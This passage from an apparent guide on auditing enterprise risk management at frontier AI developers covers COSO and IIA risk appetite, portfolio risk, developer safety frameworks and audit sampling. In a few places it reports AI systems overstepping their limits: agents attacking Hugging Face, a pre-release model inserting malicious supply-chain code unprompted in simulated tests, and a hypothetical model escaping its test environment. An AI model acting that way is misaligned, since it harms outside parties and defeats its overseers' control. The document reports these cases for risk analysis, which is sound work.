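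Technology companies may find even that hard to justify, because it is difficult to show a return on identifying a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. One risk leader told Luttenton and colleagues that without a regulatory "hammer", ERM has to be tied directly to strategy and show a return on investment.

### The 2018 guidance on environmental and social risks

COSO has dealt before with risks that are hard to see and measure. In October 2018, COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of companies, published guidance on applying the framework to environmental, social and governance risks. The two organizations had noticed that the issues in companies' sustainability reports did not always match the risks in their formal risk disclosures. For example, a company could write at length about water shortages in its sustainability report but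 not disclose them as a risk.

WBCSD members gave several reasons. Environmental and social risks are difficult to express in money, particularly when the effects are uncertain and many years away, which makes them hard to rank against other risks. Few people in a company know much about them, and sustainability staff have little contact with risk managers. A separate team of specialists often handles these risks, and colleagues may see them as less important than financial or operational risks.

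The same split could easily occur at an AI developer. Its safety researchers might publish detailed work on biological misuse while the corporate risk team keeps a register of lawsuits and data centre delays.

COSO and WBCSD want companies to bring environmental and social risks into their existing ERM process. Sustainability specialists should help identify them, and managers should check the existing inventory for any that are missing. COSO and WBCSD also want companies to look at what they affect as well as what they depend on. For example, a drinks company that draws groundwater depends on the local supply and also reduces it for nearby farmers. Most risk workshops would raise the company's dependence on the water, but fewer would raise its effect on the farmers.

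Even so, effects on other people count only if they could also affect the company, because COSO and WBCSD define these risks by their possible impact on the entity. Their examples of affected organizations include the more than 25 brands that used the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which collapsed and killed more than 1,100 workers. Another is the meat company JBS, which lost 31% of its equity value after allegations that included contaminated meat, corruption and slave labour. They argue from such cases that environmental and social issues are business issues because share prices fall when something goes wrong. This is a practical argument to put to a finance director, but it works only when the company pays for the harm.

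### Whose harm counts

In COSO's framework, a risk is the chance of an event that would "affect the achievement of strategy and business objectives". The effect may be good or bad, so the definition covers a promising new market as well as a drop in revenue. COSO's separate internal control framework covers only events that affect objectives adversely. Under either definition, an event that harms people is a risk only if it affects the company's objectives.

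For example, an AI developer that sells access to its model might have the objectives of doubling its revenue, keeping its largest business customers and releasing its next model by June. Suppose someone on its risk team raises the possibility that a terrorist group will use the model to help cause mass deaths. Following COSO's wording, the entry in the risk register might read "the possibility that a customer uses the model to cause mass harm, and regulators suspend sales". The risk still enters the register even though the objectives are all commercial, and any sensible executive would treat it as serious.

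The trouble starts with the size of the risk and the choice of response. Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Investigators would trace it to the model one time in four, and being found out would cost the company $40 billion. The expected loss to the company is then 0.001 × 0.25 × $40 billion, or $10 million a year. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year. (All these figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.)

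The company now decides to delete its usage logs after a week, so investigators would trace an attack only one time in ten. Its expected loss falls to $4 million a year, which the register records as a 60% cut in risk. Expected deaths stay at 100, and they may rise if staff had been using the old logs to spot dangerous customers.

The company could add a fourth objective, that nobody gains meaningful help from its models in causing mass casualties. The deaths would then be a failure in themselves, whether or not anyone traces the attack, and deleting the logs early would no longer look like a good response. Near misses would also count, because a customer who gets dangerous help and is arrested before using it has already defeated the objective. With only the commercial objectives, the same incident might never reach the register. The fourth objective covers only the company's own models,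 so it would not capture the harm if the company published a training method and somebody used it to build a dangerous model elsewhere.

COSO's framework allows both sets of objectives, and a defender of the framework could argue that it pushes companies towards the second. It tells them to consider the risks to their chosen strategy, but also whether that strategy might fail to align with their mission, vision and core values, and what choosing it implies. COSO holds that the most significant causes of value destruction lie in the last two areas, and warns that a company can carry out a misaligned strategy successfully and still compromise its values. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On COSO's reasoning, OpenAI would have failed in its mission if somebody used one of its models to kill thousands of people, even if that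 model had doubled its revenue.

A company's mission can shape which issues it identifies. Unilever, the consumer goods company, stated its purpose as "to make sustainable living commonplace", and from that purpose and its vision it identified issues including deforestation, human rights, fair compensation and animal testing. A company whose only stated purpose was profit would probably have listed fewer of these issues.

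The defence is a fairly sound reading of COSO, but it leaves a lot to the company. Executives consider the mission when they choose a strategy, whereas Principle 10 ties risk identification to the strategy and business objectives. Unless somebody turns the mission into a business objective, as Principle 9 would allow, the people running the risk workshop may have no objective to link the deaths to. A mission to benefit humanity is also so vague that one executive could use it to argue for delaying a model, and another for releasing it sooner because it might help cure diseases.

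Companies also write their own missions and can rewrite them. Anderson and Frigo acknowledge that the wrong mission or misguided values will create risks, but their examples of poor alignment concern the company's own growth and investment. In one, short-term cash bonuses work against a goal of long-term growth. COSO offers no outside standard for judging whether a mission is wrong.

An auditor at the AI developer could still use the framework to identify some gaps. If the company's stated mission includes public safety but none of its business objectives mention it, she can report the mismatch. If the company has a safety objective but lists no risks against it, that is a clear failure under Principle 10. But if both the mission and the objectives are purely commercial, she has no grounds under COSO for saying the company should have a safety objective. She would need a law or a public commitment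 to make that case.

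## Risk appetite and how auditors test risks against it

Once a company has set its objectives and identified the risks to them, it must decide how much of that risk to accept. Under COSO's Principle 7, the organization "defines risk appetite in the context of creating, preserving, and realizing value". Managers propose the appetite, and COSO makes the board responsible for reviewing it, challenging it and concurring with it. An auditor needs the risk appetite as a criterion. Without it, she can report that the pump company's sensor risk has a residual score of 8, but not whether 8 is too high.

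### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

The IIA defines risk appetite as the "types and amount of risk that an organization is willing to accept" in pursuing its strategies and objectives. COSO's definition, which the Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics (SCCE) quotes in a set of training slides, is nearly the same but adds "on a broad level". In 2017 the IIA defined appetite only as a level of risk. Adding "types" improved the definition, because a company may accept a lot of risk on new products but very little on patient safety, and a single level couldn't express both.

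Risk tolerance is narrower than risk appetite. The IIA added it to its glossary in 2024, defining it as "acceptable variations in performance related to achieving objectives". It uses the same units as the objective, so a manager can measure it. If the pump company aims to deliver 98% of hospital orders on time, it might tolerate a rate as low as 95%.

Risk capacity is how much risk an organization is able to handle, regardless of how much it wants to take. NC State's *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* lists it as one of four things COSO tells companies to consider when setting their appetite, along with their existing risks, tolerance and attitudes towards risk. If the pump company has enough cash to survive ten weeks without sales, its appetite for stoppages should stay well under ten weeks. The IIA's glossary has no entry for capacity, so an auditor testing it has to take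 the definition from COSO or the company.

Risk capacity is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because, like impact scores, it measures harm only up to the company's ruin, and the harm to other people may go beyond that.

### From a board's statement to a manager's limit

Suppose the pump company's board declares that it accepts very little risk of interrupting hospitals' supply and a moderate amount of risk in developing new pumps. A buyer deciding how many sensors to order can't do much with that. Managers have to translate it:

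| Level | Wording | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Appetite | Very little risk of interrupting the supply of pumps | Board |
| Tolerance | At least 95% of hospital orders on time each quarter | Head of operations |
| Limit | Four months' stock of any critical part that has only one approved supplier | Head of purchasing |
| Trigger and action | At five months' stock, reorder and tell the risk team | Buyers |

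Each translation involves a judgement that could be wrong. For instance, the 95% tolerance would allow every late order to go to the same hospital.

The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2025) recommends starting with a simple qualitative statement of risk appetite for each main category of risk. Its worked example, which uses fictitious numbers, turns an appetite into limits such as staff attrition between 2% and 5%. The practical guide by Luttenton and colleagues (COSO, 2026) likewise ties a usable appetite to thresholds, triggers and actions.

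Some companies might prefer to base the limit on risk register scores, with a rule that any risk above 10 needs the executive committee's approval. This works badly for severe risks. If impact and likelihood are each rated from 1 to 5 and multiplied, a catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores 5 and doesn't reach the committee, while fairly frequent late deliveries score 12 (4 × 3) and do. A company can fix the rule by sending every risk with the top impact score to the committee, whatever its likelihood.

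According to the IIA's *Assessing the Risk Management Process*, a practice guide that supports the 2017 standards, many organizations find risk appetite hard to put into words, and a common solution is to set a "loss tolerance". Senior managers or the board approve this sum, and people with enough authority may allow the company to exceed it. The guide warns that managers can read the figure as a plan to lose that much, and take on more risk than the company needs or wants.

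Suppose the pump company's board allows $5 million a year for product recalls, and by October recalls have cost $1 million. A production manager who is behind schedule sees $4 million left and skips a final inspection. He has treated the figure as a budget, though the board meant it as a ceiling. People can misread a limit on probability in the same way. If a developer's board permits a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe and the current estimate is 0.04%, somebody will notice that the company could drop an expensive safeguard and still comply. Safety engineers often pair a limit with a duty to keep reducing the risk wherever the cost is reasonable, and a frontier AI developer would be wise to do the same.

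In its practice guide, the IIA also warns against broad statements of risk appetite, which each level of the company has to interpret for itself. Purchasing may take "very little risk" to mean four months of stock, while the factory may take it to mean two weeks. Fixed figures set at the top can also become outdated, after which managers stop using the appetite to make decisions.

### How auditors test for it

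The IIA's guide to the old Standard 2120 describes tests that still suit the current edition. Auditors first find out whether the organization has a risk appetite by reading policies and minutes and talking to directors and executives, which the IIA says will generally reveal it. A signed statement makes this easy. Without one, auditors can infer the appetite from past decisions, such as a board's refusal to buy parts from a factory in an earthquake zone. But they are then judging the organization's conduct by a criterion derived from that conduct, so they will tend to find that the conduct meets it.

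An auditor can't simply treat a missing risk appetite statement as a failure. In the maturity model in the IIA's practice guide, companies state and communicate their risk appetite only at the fourth of five stages, and the IIA accepts that a solid second or third stage may be enough for some companies.

If a statement exists, the auditor interviews staff at various levels to find out whether they know it. COSO suggests that directors ask whether all managers, not only the chief risk officer, can explain the appetite and how it might influence a specific decision. Asking about a decision is much more revealing than asking someone to recite the statement. The auditor might ask a buyer what he would do if a sensor shipment arrived half full and the next one would cost double. A buyer who would wait a few months for the price to fall doesn't understand the appetite, even if he can quote it.

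Finally, the auditor compares the risks that managers have accepted with the risk appetite. Suppose managers accepted 30 risks last year and 24 fall within the limits. Of the other six, the executive committee approved four in writing, as the policy allows. A department head approved one without the authority to do so, and nobody can show who approved the last. The auditor reports those two as findings.

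The comparison is reliable only if the ratings are accurate, and a manager who wants to keep a risk has a reason to rate it low. The sensor's residual score of 8 depends on having six months of stock, so an auditor should count the sensors in the warehouse. She should also check when the limits last changed, because if the board raised a limit the week after the company exceeded it, the register will show no breach.

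### When management accepts too much risk

Storing the sensors costs the pump company $2 million a year, and the head of purchasing decides to run the stock down to one month. She records the decision and the finance director agrees to it. The chief audit executive hears about it during an audit of the warehouse. Standard 11.5 of the IIA's 2024 edition governs what she does next:

1. She decides whether the accepted risk exceeds the company's risk appetite or tolerance. One month of stock against a limit of four is an easy case.
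2. She normally raises it with the managers who own the risk. This is good practice rather than a requirement, and it often settles the matter.
3. If she still concludes that managers have accepted too much risk, she must discuss it with senior management.
4. If she determines that senior management has not resolved the matter, she must escalate it to the board.
5. The board decides. It can order the stock restored, or it can accept the risk and change the limit.

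Under Standard 11.5, the chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk. She cannot order the sensors, and if the board accepts the risk after a full explanation, she has done her duty. The standard sets no deadline for any of the steps, which matters if the plant could close next month. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, advises agreeing with the board on how to document and communicate risk that managers accept beyond the appetite. This is much easier to do before there is a particular risk and a particular executive to argue about.

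The current trigger is narrower than the old one in one respect. The 2017 edition required the chief audit executive to act when managers had accepted a level of risk that "may be unacceptable to the organization", even if no one had written down a limit. Standard 11.5 ties the discussion to risk appetite or tolerance, so executives at a company that has set neither can reply that there is nothing to exceed. The chief audit executive could answer that the standard also contains a general duty to communicate unacceptable levels of risk, but she would be arguing from her own opinion of what is acceptable.

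The process also ends at the board. Nothing in Standard 11.5 requires her to tell hospitals, a regulator or anyone else outside the company.

### Adding the risks together

Managers can keep every risk within its limit and still expose the company to more risk than the board accepts. COSO addresses this in Principle 14, under which the organization "develops and evaluates a portfolio view of risk". Executives look at all the risks together, including how they affect each other. At the pump company, the sensor plant and the warehouse with the spare sensors might stand beside the same river. Each looks safe enough in its own register entry because the other is a backup, but one flood would take out both.

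The effect is clearest with probabilities. Suppose a frontier AI developer's board accepts at most a 0.1% chance a year that its models cause a catastrophe. The company releases three models at the start of the year, and its risk team estimates that each carries a 1 in 2,000 chance, or 0.05%, of causing one that year. (These numbers are invented, and estimating such chances without past cases is a hard problem in itself.) A release committee reviews each model separately, sees that 0.05% is below 0.1%, and approves all three. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

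1 − (1 − 0.0005)³ ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.15%.

The company has broken its limit by half, although no single decision broke it.

This calculation assumes that the three risks are independent. If the models share a weakness, for instance because they all depend on the same filter for dangerous requests, the catastrophes would tend to occur together. The chance of at least one would then be between 0.05% and 0.15%, so the company might be within its limit. But one failure would affect three products at once and could do more damage.

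The board could divide its limit equally, allowing each of the three models a risk of about 1 in 3,000. It could instead keep a running total, in which case the first two releases would use up the whole 0.1% and the third would have to wait or become safer. Older models should also count toward the total. If every model stays in service for two years at the same annual risk, the company will have six in service during the second year, with a combined risk of about 0.3%.

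An auditor can test much of this without accepting any of the risk estimates. She can ask who adds up the risk across models and look for the total in the release committee's minutes. If the committee has only considered models one at a time, the company lacks a portfolio view, however careful each review was.

COSO's portfolio view of risk covers only one organization. If five developers each kept to an annual risk limit of 0.1%, the public would face a combined risk of up to about 0.5% a year, and none of their auditors would find a breach of the limit to report.

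### Capability thresholds as statements of appetite

Frontier AI developers have written a good deal about how dangerous a model would have to be before they would act, mostly in the form of capability thresholds. For example, a developer might say that if a model can give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards.

A capability threshold resembles a limit with a trigger and an action. It is easier to test than a probability, since an auditor can read the evaluation results and check whether the safeguards were in place on the release date. A risk appetite also doesn't need a number, and GARP advises beginning with qualitative statements. In these respects, a developer with capability thresholds is better off than a company whose board has written only a general statement about prudence.

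A capability threshold describes what a model can do before safeguards, which is close to inherent risk, whereas risk appetite is the risk the company will accept after safeguards. A threshold also leaves the company free to accept all the risk below it, and a dozen models that each fall just short may together be more dangerous than one that crosses it. If a developer states its risk appetite anywhere, it does so in what it writes about how good the safeguards must be.

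OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) comes closest to a conventional risk appetite. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so it counts harm to outsiders directly. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. The framework also specifies who may accept the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) relies on critical capability levels and on a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptably low. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, now centres on plans for safety work and reports on risk.

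| Developer | What the framework states | Who may accept the remaining risk | Probability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the editions before 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | High and Critical capability levels, with safeguards for each | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal safety group; the board may reverse the decision | None |
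| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, with a safety case for models that reach them | An internal governance body | None |

The frameworks change often. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor at OpenAI should therefore check which version was in force on the day of each decision.

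None of the three developers sets a probability limit, so nobody could add up the risks as in the previous example and compare the total with a limit. An auditor could still ask whether anyone considers the models together. The more serious problem is that "sufficiently" and "acceptably" have no meaning until executives apply them, and the auditor would be testing those same executives' decisions.

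### Anthropic's rewritten policy

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. "Acceptable" was vague, but an auditor could still test the core of the commitment. They could list the safeguards Anthropic had specified for a capability threshold, find the date a model crossed it, and check whether training or deployment continued without those safeguards.

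Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

An auditor could still check whether Anthropic issues its Risk Reports when it should, whether the evidence in its files supports them, and whether staff finished the work in the roadmap. She could also read the minutes to see what directors knew when they considered the change. She could not test whether the company has a "significant lead" unless Anthropic defines the term, because a company could be ahead on one measure and behind on another at the same time. Possible measures include benchmark scores, revenue and months of progress.

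The condition also makes the amount of risk Anthropic accepts depend on its rivals. If a competitor catches up, Anthropic may continue work it would otherwise have paused, even though its own model is no safer than before. The argument for this is serious, because the public may gain nothing if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, and could lose if the least careful company takes the lead. A promise that executives would break under pressure is also a poor audit criterion, and a weaker one that they will keep may be more useful. But the argument about rivals depends on predicting what they would do, and an auditor could ask to see the evidence for that prediction.

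Even after the policy change, Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). An auditor should record such decisions because they show how much risk the company will accept in practice, which its published policy may not.

### OpenAI's Critical finding for GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI expects safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. On August 7, 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical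 model on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities.

Much of this is ordinary audit work. An auditor could establish when test results first pointed to Critical, how long it took to tighten the controls, and which projects carried on in the meantime. She could compare the list of approved testers with the access logs. She could check what the internal safety group recommended, who accepted the remaining risk, and whether the board's safety committee saw the decision before customers got the model. If an executive overruled the safety group and nobody recorded the reasons, that would be a finding even if the release did no harm.

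She could not determine whether the remaining risk was within OpenAI's appetite. The best public figure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of Astra slipped malicious code into software that others install (a supply-chain attack) in 29.2% of the institute's simulated runs. Nobody had asked the model to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

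The institute ran those tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, switched off. The 29.2% is therefore closer to a measure of inherent risk. To estimate residual risk from it, OpenAI would need to know how often the filters fail, how many people can use the model without them, and how closely a simulation resembles a real network. Even with perfect answers, the auditor would have only the words "sufficiently minimize" to compare the resulting number against.

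If the auditor thought the release was too dangerous, she could still go to senior management and then to the board under Standard 11.5. The executives could reply that they had followed the framework, which allows them to accept the remaining risk. She would need either a risk limit or very strong evidence about the safeguards to take her objection much further.

### Harm to people who never agreed

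Asking developers for a clearer limit raises a moral problem. A company can accept a risk to its own money, but it imposes a risk when it endangers the lives of strangers who have no share in the profits and no vote on the board. On this view, "risk appetite" is the wrong idea for catastrophic AI risk, and nobody has given a board the authority to set a limit such as "no more than 0.1% a year".

One reply is that refusing to write the figure down does not protect anyone, because a developer that releases a model has decided to run whatever risk comes with it. If the company publishes a written limit, outsiders can see that decision and object to it.

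Developers sometimes try to avoid the problem by declaring that they have no appetite for catastrophic harm. No release is completely safe, so a developer that took this literally would never release a model. An auditor would have to report a breach at every release or conclude that the developer does not mean what it declared.

Chemical plants and aircraft also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. But public regulators set many of the limits in those industries, and companies set their own risk appetite within them. The comparison therefore supports an external limit on the risk that AI developers may take. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define in advance what risk they find acceptable, but it largely leaves the level to them.

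In an early paper on risk appetite, COSO asks how far the risks a company accepts should reflect its stakeholders' attitudes, and the IIA counts the public among an organization's stakeholders. An auditor could therefore ask whose views the board considered when it set the company's risk appetite. If the board heard only from investors and customers, the auditor could report that, although neither COSO nor the IIA requires a company to consult the public or to do what the public wants.

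The benefits of AI complicate the objection but don't answer it. Outsiders may gain from better medicines or cheaper software, and a limit low enough to stop every release would deprive them of those gains. But the people who die may not be the people who gain, and the company is a poor judge of the trade because it earns money from releases.

The objection is right about who should make the final decision, but it doesn't weaken the case for a written limit. It also affects how an auditor words her report. She can write that a release was "within the appetite approved by the board" if the evidence supports it, but she should not call the risk "acceptable", because the people who would bear most of it have not agreed to it.

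## How an audit of risk identification is carried out

Comparing accepted risks with the company's risk appetite tests only the risks that somebody has written down. To find risks missing from the register, an auditor has to audit risk identification itself. The IIA's practice guide *Assessing the Risk Management Process, 2nd Edition* explains how to plan that work. The IIA published it on July 29, 2024, and IIA Nederland, the Dutch institute, states that it supersedes the first edition of March 2019.

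The IIA updated the guide to align it with the 2024 standards. The 2019 edition starts from Standard 2120, which no longer exists as a separate rule, and takes its planning steps from the old 2200 series, now Standards 13.1 to 13.6. The guide's subjects seem to have changed less than the standards behind it. The IIA describes the second edition as covering maturity, risk appetite, culture, governance and ERM, all of which the 2019 edition also covers. The second edition is free only to IIA members, so the 2019 edition, which anyone can read, remains the fullest open account of the method. Both editions are recommended guidance, and an auditor can conform to the standards without following either.

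### Planning the engagement

The 2019 edition of the IIA's guide, which is mostly about planning, divides the audit into two parts. Auditors first identify the principles that the company's risk management follows, then judge whether those principles are appropriate and effective.

Suppose a frontier AI developer has 1,500 staff and sells access to three models. A corporate risk team keeps the register, and a separate safety group tests the models. The chief audit executive assigns one auditor to examine risk identification and hires a biologist and a computer security specialist to help her. (The company and all its figures are invented, and the example assumes that she gets the access she needs.)

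She begins with the company's context. One key issue, according to the IIA, is whether managers have stated any objectives for risk management. Managers at this company have done so in the risk policy, which commits them to identify any risk of severe harm, to the company or the public, before starting the activity that creates it. Without a stated objective, she would have to agree with the board on what the process is for before she could judge it.

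Next, the auditor gathers information. The IIA advises looking beyond the usual policies and minutes. For example, a business case for a new project may explain why the project could earn less than hoped, and that reason may be missing from the risk register. At an AI developer, the equivalent sources are release memos, evaluation reports and the safety group's slides.

The auditor then does a preliminary risk assessment, which in this kind of audit covers the ways the risk process itself could fail. The IIA sorts these into culture, governance and process. Staff may not report bad news to their superiors, the board may neglect its oversight, or managers may pay too little attention to emerging risks. The auditor rates each failure for likelihood and impact and spends the most time on those rated highest. Here, those are that safety researchers' concerns never reach the risk team and that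 nobody reassesses a model after it changes.

The IIA allows auditors at companies with mature processes to reuse managers' risk assessment at this step, which saves time in a payroll audit, for example. But when auditors review risk identification, they are examining that assessment, so they make their own.

Auditors then set the objective and criteria. The IIA describes the usual objective as telling the board and senior managers how mature the company's risk management is and whether that matches their expectations. Auditors use the company's existing criteria if these are adequate. If not, they develop criteria with management, the board or both, drawing on company policy, law and professional guidance. Working with the board is safer, since managers have an interest in easy criteria. Our auditor chooses the narrower objective of determining whether the company identifies risks of severe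 harm in time to act on them. Her criteria are the risk policy and COSO's Principles 10 and 15.

### How mature is mature enough

The IIA recommends comparing the company with a maturity model, a scale of development against which auditors can place an organization. Its example has five stages:

| Stage | Culture | Who takes part | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Initial | People think risk belongs to internal audit | Chief audit executive, audit committee chair | Auditors use risk to choose what to audit |
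| 2 Repeatable | People consider risk when the need arises | Business managers | Managers assess risks and controls as needed |
| 3 Defined | Internal audit and control teams share risk information | Senior executives and directors | Those teams share a language and a method |
| 4 Managed | Strategic planning includes risk, and the company communicates its appetite | The board and all levels of management | The whole organization uses one language and a consistent method |
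| 5 Optimized | Risk enters every decision, as well as pay and goals | Everyone | The company also adds its risks together and reports the total |

A company can be at different stages at once, for instance with a strong process and a weak culture. The IIA doubts that the top stage is practical for every company, so it accepts a solid stage 2 or 3 for some and lets each organization choose the stage that suits it.

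This is sensible advice for most companies. The pump company could manage quite well at stage 2, because a risk it misses will usually lead to a bad quarter, after which somebody adds the risk to the register. A company whose missed risk could kill thousands of people can't rely on learning from experience in this way.

In the IIA's fuller descriptions of the stages, a company at stage 3 may still keep several risk registers and assess risks only as needed, and its leaders may not always consider those risks. Control and compliance teams don't assess risks regularly until stage 4, when they may also deal with significant risks as they arise. A frontier developer's models can change between annual assessments, so it needs to do both, and a middle stage isn't enough for catastrophic risk.

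Even a company at stage 5 could have missed its worst risk, because the scale measures how widely people share and use risk information, not whether the list of risks is complete. The IIA also describes companies at stage 5 as linking managers' pay to indicators based on identified risks. This might do harm, because a manager paid that way may earn more by identifying fewer risks, and for events that almost never happen, the indicator would mostly reward luck.

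It would be better to treat catastrophic risks separately. The board could accept stage 2 for office leases but, for severe harm, require a single risk register, reassessment after every major change, and a direct route from the safety group to the board. The auditor can test for each of these. It is less certain that boards would set such a standard without pressure. KPMG's *Situación de la Gestión de Riesgos Empresariales en 2025* (2025), a Spanish comparison of industries, found that banks and insurers had more mature risk management than other sectors, which KPMG attributed mainly to stricter regulation.

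### Scope and work program

Auditing a company's entire risk process takes a lot of work, so the IIA lets auditors limit the scope to certain units, locations or objectives. At a minimum, they should confirm that people follow the company's risk procedures and that the procedures comply with outside requirements. That minimum is low, because staff can follow a procedure that doesn't work. Our auditor covers all three models over the past twelve months and includes the safety group, although nobody there describes their work as enterprise risk management.

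The auditor must also decide whom to ask. Interviews with directors and executives are quick but yield little detail, and the IIA warns that people at the top may not represent everyone else, especially on culture. Surveys and walk-throughs with line managers provide more detail, but people may interpret the questions differently, and many will not have time to answer. She uses both approaches, but spends most of her time with the people who build and test the models.

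The work program lists her tests. The IIA offers a set of general activities for this purpose and cautions that they do not add up to a complete program. Some of hers come from that set and others are additions:

| What she wants to know | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the register include the significant risks? | Compile an independent list and compare |
| Do managers consider the risks that staff report? | Examine a random sample of 59 reports |
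| Do staff report what worries them? | Interview 20 researchers in confidence; read ethics investigations for signs of retaliation |
| Does a major change lead to a new assessment? | List every major change and find the assessment that followed |
| Are the low ratings still right? | Reassess ten low-rated entries |
| Do executives use the register? | Read the papers for the last three release decisions |

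The test of low ratings comes from an older IIA advisory. NC State ERM Initiative's *Internal Audit and Risk Oversight* summarizes the advisory, which told auditors to occasionally include some lower-rated risks in their plans to make sure those risks had not changed.

### The independent list

The first test is a gap analysis like the one at the pump company, so she makes her own list of risks before opening the 85-entry register. She draws on what the three models can do and who uses them, published research, accidents in other industries, and long conversations with the biologist and the security specialist. They include a risk if it could cause mass casualties or threaten the company's survival. When the list reaches 25 risks, a colleague dates it and files a copy to show that she didn't change it later.

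She opens the register only after finishing her own list of 25 risks. A vague entry such as "misuse of our models" could match almost anything, so she counts a match only if the entry describes the same event and has an owner whose response would address it. She finds 19 of the 25 in the register, then searches the minutes and files for the other six.

| Risk missing from the register | What the files contain | Result |
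|---|---|---|
| Flood at a leased data centre | An April memo: the company can move the work elsewhere within a day | Documented exclusion |
| Bankruptcy of a small cloud supplier | Risk committee minutes: the loss would be too small to matter | Documented exclusion |
| A model helps someone design a nuclear weapon | A specialists' note: getting the material is the main barrier; review yearly | Documented exclusion |
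| A model already on sale gets new tools and, with them, dangerous abilities | Nothing | Gap |
| A contractor leaks test material on dangerous biology | Nothing | Gap |
| A model under test reaches systems outside the test environment | Researchers discussed it in a chat channel, but nobody told the risk team | Gap |

An exclusion counts only if someone with the authority to make it recorded the reason at the time, rather than after the audit began, and the reason still holds. The auditor also asks a weapons specialist to check the note explaining the nuclear exclusion, because a mistake there would be worse than any of the gaps.

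The 25 risks are the ones three people thought of, not a random sample of all the risks that exist. Managers had considered 22 of them, but that does not mean the company has identified 88% of its risks.

Biologists have a method that gets slightly further. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Managers have "caught" 88 significant risks, 85 in the register and 3 in documented exclusions. The auditor's separate catch was 25, of which 22 were already marked. That suggests a total of

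88 × 25 ÷ 22 = 100 risks.

Managers and the auditor have found 91 risks between them, which leaves an estimated total of about nine on neither list. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but the auditor and the managers read the same research and talk to the same people, so a risk that one of them notices is more likely to occur to the other. That inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low, perhaps by a lot. The figure is useful mainly for showing a board that two lists that agree closely may still leave out many risks.

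### What 59 clean reports prove

The company asks staff to report possible risks through an online form, and they sent in 2,400 reports last year. The policy requires somebody with the right expertise to assess each one within 30 days and record a decision. The auditor takes the full list from the form's database, because the risk team's log might omit reports the team lost. She picks 59 at random and finds that staff handled every one as the policy requires.

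Why 59? Suppose that staff really mishandle 5% of reports. The chance that a report picked at random is clean is then 0.95, and the chance that 59 in a row are clean is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, or just under 5%.

If the failure rate were higher than 5%, a clean sample would be even less likely. So either the failure rate is below 5%, or she has drawn a sample that would occur less than one time in twenty. Auditors state this as 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%, which would also depend on what she believed beforehand. The smallest sample that supports this conclusion is 59, because with 58 reports the chance of a clean sample at a 5% failure rate is 5.1%.

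The usual margin of error around an average doesn't work here because it depends on how much the results vary. The 59 results are identical, so the margin would be zero. The National Academies describe the same problem in estimating amounts of money from audit samples that contain no errors. Auditors therefore use the calculation above or tables built for the purpose. An audit guide from HUD, the US housing department, is slightly more cautious, with a sample of 64 items, rounded up to 65, for the same confidence and failure rate.

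The limit falls slowly as the sample grows. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, reproduced from an accountants' guide, gives a limit of 1.5% for 200 clean items and 1.0% for 300. A single failure among the 200 raises the limit to 2.4%. To reach 0.1%, she would need almost 3,000 clean items. The company received fewer than that, so she could read them all instead.

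A 5% limit may be fine for expense claims, but here it would allow more than a hundred of the 2,400 reports to be mishandled, and one of those could be an important warning. If staff had mishandled exactly one report, her sample of 59 would have had about a 2.5% chance of including it. For severe harms, she should read every relevant report instead of sampling. She can find them by searching the database for mentions of weapons, hacking or loss of control, which might return 140 reports. The random sample then covers the rest.

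The calculation also assumes that the auditor judges each item correctly. The PCAOB, which regulates American audit firms, separates the chance that a sample contains a representative share of failures from how the auditor treats the items in it in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. If she accepts "noted, no action" as proof that somebody considered a report, 59 clean results mainly reflect her low standard of evidence.

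Even a perfect sample covers only reports that somebody sent. The conversation about a model escaping its test environment took place in a chat channel, so it was not among the 2,400 reports she sampled from. Managers consider a risk through the reporting channel only if somebody notices it, reports it and gets a proper response. Suppose staff notice half of the serious risks and report 60% of those they notice, and the company properly considers 99% of the reports. The chance that a serious risk is reported and properly considered is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.99, or just under 30%. Her sample covers only the last of these figures, and raising it to 100% would increase the overall chance only to 30%.

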